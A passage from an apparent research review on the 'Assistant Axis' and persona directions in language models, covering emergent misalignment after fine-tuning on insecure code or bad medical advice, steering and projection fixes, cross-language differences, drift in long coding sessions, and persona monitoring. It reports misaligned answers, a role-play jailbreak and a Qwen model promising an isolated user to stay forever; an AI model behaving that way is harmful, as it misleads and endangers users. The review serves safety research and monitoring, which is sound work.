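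Drake and Eberstadt found the effect in the last row of the table in a real model. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, which made 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Steering the model away from its misalignment direction during training, as a developer might intuitively do, roughly doubled the rate, to an average of 49.7% over three runs and a high of 51.2%. Steering along random directions of the same size gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%.

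Projecting the direction out of the activations, by contrast, holds the projection at zero, and training cannot restore it by changing the weights. Drake and Eberstadt did this while training Qwen2.5-32B to write insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. The model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code, so it had still learned the narrow task. These results come from a single training run.

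They conclude that removing the direction works when the harm in the data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is obvious, as in bad medical advice. But the two experiments also used different operations, model sizes and kinds of fine-tuning. When Nadaf projected the direction out of a model as it learned to give bad advice, misalignment fell to zero, though the model also failed to learn the advice. This suggests that whether the direction is subtracted or projected out matters at least as much as the type of data. Testing both operations on the same medical data would settle the question.

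Where the projection takes place also matters. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates rather than the activations, the misalignment rate barely changed (26.6% versus 26.7%). Editing the weights after harmful training also failed. In the clearest case, the misalignment returned, and about 97% of the structure behind it re-formed inside the subspace he had cleared.

### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

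The way a developer fine-tunes a model can also determine which way it moves. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, the cheaper and more common option for outside developers, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. At rank 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so the correction needs only 320,000 numbers.

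In a separate experiment from the one on medical advice, Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code with both low-rank and full fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning moved the activations toward the misalignment direction, and 3.4% of answers were misaligned. Full fine-tuning moved the activations away from it, and 0.3% of answers were misaligned. The researchers suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate skill for insecure code, so the training draws on a bad character that the model already has. Consistent with this explanation, misalignment was highest at rank 1 (10.4%) and fell to 1.3% at rank 64.

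This doesn't make full fine-tuning safe, since training the same model this way on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. Moving away from the misalignment direction isn't evidence of better character either, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model nearly as far away.

Drake and Eberstadt also used a measure closer to distance from the assistant. They took the difference between the activations of the chat model and its base model, then checked how far fine-tuning had moved the chat model back toward the base. The movement was nearly the same for secure and insecure code and for both kinds of fine-tuning, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, yet only the low-rank model trained on insecure code became noticeably misaligned. This direction isn't the Assistant Axis, and the movement came from training rather than conversation. But in this case, movement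 toward a bad character predicted harm much better than general movement away from the chat model, which barely predicted it.

### Choosing a direction to train against

A developer who wants to train against a misalignment direction has to find the right one first, because a direction found with one kind of harmful data may not protect against another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the directions that appeared in Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, after different kinds of harmful training. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

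They also doubt that misalignment of this kind is a change of persona. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, a model was more likely to give evil answers to prompts that resembled its harmful training data. The average correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the evilness of the answer was −0.73. Models that were simply told to be evil didn't show this pattern. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly mainly on prompts close to its training data, an anchor on its general character could miss the problem, and a developer would do better to test the model on such prompts.

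The same difficulty would arise if someone trained a model to keep a high projection on the Assistant Axis. Training could make the model more assistant-like, or it could change how the model represents its characters so that a villain also has a high projection. In the second case, the model's behavior would stay the same and the projection would no longer be useful as a warning sign. Zhao and colleagues avoid training on the projection directly by penalizing changes in the model's answers. A developer who did the same could then measure the projection in long conversations with distressed users, as a more independent check on whether the model had kept its assistant persona.

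## Other languages, newer models and long coding sessions

Nearly all the evidence on the Assistant Axis comes from short English conversations with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. However, one 2026 study rebuilt the axis in 31 languages, and another tested how 23 models behave after long coding sessions.

### The axis in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, published in November 2026, computed one axis per language by subtracting the average role vector from the average default-answer vector, as before. GPT-5.6 Sol translated a set of role prompts and questions from English into 30 other languages, and Qwen 3 32B answered them in each language.

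The axes for other languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The similarity between two English runs was 0.969. Squaring the cosine similarity gives the share of an axis's squared length that lies along the English direction, which is 83% for Spanish and 14% for Swahili.

Noise explains little of the Swahili result. Two Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886. If each run gives the true direction plus independent noise, noise should shrink the cosine between Swahili and English by a factor of about

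√(0.886 × 0.969) ≈ 0.93

Correcting for this raises the Swahili figure only from 0.378 to about 0.41. Poor translation is harder to rule out, because no native speaker checked the prompts. If both Swahili runs used the same flawed translations, their results would match but still be wrong.

Similarity to the English axis rose with a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the languages, was 0.774.

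| Share of web pages | Languages | Average cosine with the English axis | Role-play answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 11 | 0.846 | 82.4% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Below 0.1% | 9 | 0.577 | 37.9% |

The number of tokens a language needs per character explained part of the trend. Similarity of basic vocabulary to English didn't explain it. The last column suggests that Qwen plays characters less well in languages it has seen less of, so fewer answers go into those axes. That didn't explain the trend either, because the correlation stayed at 0.774 when the researchers used every answer, in character or not.

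The size of the difference depends on the method. When the researchers built the assistant direction as a persona vector instead, the average cosine with English was 0.713 for the languages with the least web text. The trend also appeared in the other two models, strongly in Gemma (rank correlation 0.834) and more weakly in Llama (0.482). Web share is only a stand-in for the training data, which Alibaba hasn't published, so the study can't show that scarce text causes the difference.

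Most of the axes still seem to concern assistance. The researchers used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a direction makes a model more likely to output. The first word it returned was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. For Swahili it was "subsidies", which is harder to interpret.

Chinese doesn't fit the trend. It has plenty of web text, yet its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English one, the lowest of the 11 languages in the top group. Its default and role-play answers were also further apart than in any other language. The researchers suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona may include some rule-following, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This is a guess, though the lens did return "adherence" near the assistant end of the Chinese axis.

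### Why an English threshold fails in other languages

Lu and colleagues used English answers to set the minimum for activation capping, and Qwen's average default answer falls below that minimum in all 30 other languages. The cap would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in the ones with the least web text. An alarm with the same threshold could go off throughout a harmless conversation in Swahili.

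Qwen can have a lower projection in Swahili and still be as much of an assistant as it is in English. In the toy example, the English default projects to 6 and the average role to 2. Suppose that writing in Swahili lowers every projection by 3. The Swahili default would then be at 3 and the average role at −1, as far apart as in English, but a minimum of 5 would misclassify the default as slipping into character.

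Some of the narrowing is real, because the default and the roles were closer together in languages with less web text. The researchers think a smaller push might therefore move the model out of its assistant persona in those languages, which would fit earlier findings that jailbreaks work better there. To test this, they measured how far the most harmful answers to a jailbreak in each language lay from that language's default along the English axis. The distance, as a share of the typical activation length, was 0.080 in high-resource languages (those with the most web text), 0.072 in the middle group and 0.057 in low-resource ones.

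However, the English axis registers only part of a movement in another direction. If a model moves a distance *L* along its own language's axis, the English axis shows

*L* × (cosine between the two axes)

Dividing the three distances by the average cosines in the table gives about 0.095, 0.093 and 0.099. The check is rough, because the jailbreak covered only eight of these languages and the groups don't match exactly. But it suggests that Qwen may move about the same distance in every group before it gives a harmful answer, and that the English axis captures less of that movement in low-resource languages.

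Steering depends much less on which language the axis comes from. The jailbreak told Qwen to play an amoral chatbot invented by Machiavelli, and the researchers translated this prompt and the harmful requests into nine languages. Steering toward the assistant cut harmful assistance by more than half, while steering away raised it only a little. When they steered away along each language's own axis, the rate of harmful assistance was 2.1 percentage points higher than along the English axis. When they steered toward the assistant, the own-language axis reduced harmful assistance slightly more, but the difference was statistically clear at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 points.

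A developer could therefore probably reuse the English direction for steering, but not the English minimum for capping. The two-point figure is an average over nine languages, so the difference could be larger in Swahili. The researchers ran the steering test only on Qwen and didn't test whether capping prevents harm in other languages.

### What long coding sessions change

When Lu and colleagues simulated coding conversations of up to 15 turns, the projection stayed in the assistant's usual range. *ContextEcho*, first released in May 2026, covers much longer conversations. It uses 57 real sessions from 29 users of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. The main session has 1,242 user turns and 9,643 messages in total from the user and the model.

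The researchers copied the session at 12 points and asked the model under test a personal question in each copy, so that no question could affect the rest of the session. For example, they asked what its favorite programming language was and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless text with the same length and turn structure.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed any personal preference got a 3, and one that simply declared for Python got a 0. The drift gap is

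gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

All 23 models, from 10 organizations, read the same main session. The gap was at least 0.30 in 17 of them. These are some of the results:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the coding session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
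| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The last two models have almost the same gap for different reasons. Llama disclaimed preferences in both conditions, while Opus 4.1 stated them freely even after filler, so its score had little room to fall. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model is stable or that its default was never the cautious behavior that scores well.

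These results contradict the earlier finding less directly than they seem to. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions. ContextEcho interrupts the coding to ask about the model itself, and such questions lower the projection regardless of the coding. A model could stay near the assistant persona while fixing bugs and still answer a question about itself differently afterward.

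The new finding is that the earlier conversation affects the answer even when the latest message is identical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, while Sonnet 4.6 went from almost no gap at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Across all 57 sessions, however, the effect didn't build up. The gap was present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly after that, so the 15-turn limit in the original experiment is probably not why it found little drift.

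The content of the session also matters little, since shuffled and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the real one. The style of the transcript may matter more, because Claude Code sessions caused roughly twice as much drift as Codex sessions in the same model. A Claude model wrote the replies in the main session, so the other companies' models may have been partly imitating Claude, much as debating models pick up their partners' habits.

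### How far the coding results bear on safety

Drift can be harmless, as when a model says it likes Python. Six models that drifted on other questions kept their basic identity, with an average gap of only 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?" The researchers say their benchmark measures how a model talks and advise against using it to rank models by safety.

The practical problems the researchers found were mostly with format. When asked for one bash command and nothing else, four Claude models typically wrote 1.5 to 10 times as much after a real session as after filler. Real sessions did not affect Sonnet 4.6's responses to requests for an exact output, such as a fixed piece of JSON. They helped models continue the same task, but the researchers attribute this to useful information in the session.

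The scores depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 5, the main model in the test of all 57 sessions, had an average gap of 0.166 according to the primary judge and −0.116 according to the harshest of the other four, so the judges disagreed about whether it had drifted at all. They agreed more on comparisons between models, and all of them placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

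Newer models aren't reliably more stable. In September 2026, the researchers added three recent models to a ten-session comparison. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had 0.01. The earlier Opus 4.8 had a gap of only 0.04, so a developer can't assume that a stability result for one version holds for the next.

Qwen 3 32B drifted in all 57 sessions, with an average gap of 0.469. The researchers steered it back along the Assistant Axis by up to 1.5 times the difference in projection between a drifted context and an empty one. The projection recovered, but the score on personal questions fell slightly. Restoring the projection was therefore not enough to bring back the default way of talking in this experiment. The researchers tried only four strengths at a single layer, so this isn't strong evidence that the axis is irrelevant.

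### Compaction and a short reminder

Coding agents regularly compact their context by replacing the older part of a session with a summary so that the rest fits. If drift came from text accumulating over a long session, compaction might undo it. Across the 169 compactions in the sessions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.019.

This rules out a full reset but not a partial one. The measurements came from Sonnet 5, whose gap started at only about 0.17, so a drop of 0.074 would be almost half of it. Drift in four Claude models in the main session rose after compaction about as often as it fell, which gives some further support. The result is also to be expected if a little coding work is enough to cause the shift, since the agent resumes coding right after the summary.

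A reminder of about 78 tokens had a much larger effect. It told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. It then showed one example of a bare command as an answer. The researchers compared it with a placebo of the same structure that asked for unit conversions and didn't mention the model's identity. Both tests in this table used Sonnet 5:

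| Inserted after the coding session | Score on personal questions (0 to 3) | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 | 82.1% |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 | 89.4% |
| Reminder | 2.91 | 90.2% |

The format test used four kinds of output that the reminder had never demonstrated, such as a table of comma-separated values. The placebo did as well as the reminder on this test, within the margin of error, so any short exchange with tidy answers may be enough to restore the format. The reminder's content clearly mattered on the personal questions. The reminder's effect on those questions was still present about 100 messages later, when most of the improvement in format had faded.

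But the reminder practically contains the answers. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally say so when asked what code it finds beautiful. The reminder also made Sonnet 4.5 more guarded than it was without any coding session, with a score of 3.00 compared with 1.47 after filler. Repeating the instruction before and after the session worked slightly better still, with a score of 2.99 on Sonnet 5.

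The researchers didn't test the reminder in emotional conversations or on harmful requests, and they didn't check whether it changed the projection. Their results therefore don't show that a reminder would have helped the isolated user who received a message from Qwen promising to stay forever.

### Reasoning, mixture-of-experts and commercial models

No published study appears to have extracted the Assistant Axis from a model while it reasons at length before answering. This is a significant gap because many current models work this way. Such a model could reason about a request in a neutral voice and then answer as a pirate, or the reverse, so averaging over the whole output might hide the change. The original experiments avoided this problem by switching off Qwen's thinking mode.

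The closest work on reasoning models is *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), which built persona vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B using only the text after the reasoning. In one example, steering toward an "arbiter" persona made the model stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. Reasoning models can therefore have persona directions that affect how they reason. No one has yet tested whether one of these directions separates the default assistant from other personas, or whether a low projection on it predicts harm.

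Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are in a similar position. Costa and Vicente recorded the activations of one, Qwen3-235B-A22B, while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. Its layers add to a residual stream, as in the models Lu and colleagues studied, so the same subtraction should be possible. But Costa and Vicente measured how widely the characters were spread and did not locate the assistant among them. ContextEcho reports a gap of 0.40 for the same model, but that gap measures behavior.

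Evidence from the internals of commercial models is just as limited. OpenAI's "assistant persona" feature in GPT-4o is the nearest equivalent of the Assistant Axis, but OpenAI tested it on models that had been fine-tuned on harmful data, not on models that had drifted during a chat. ContextEcho covers many commercial models but could analyze only their text.

There is no known public measurement of a commercial model on the Assistant Axis. Developers may be making such measurements privately, and if they disclosed them, they would most likely do so in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, covers a wide variety of pre-release evaluations. Finding out whether any 2026 card reports persona monitoring would require reading the cards in full. Even if a card reported a pre-release persona test, that wouldn't show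 that the company tracks drift after release.
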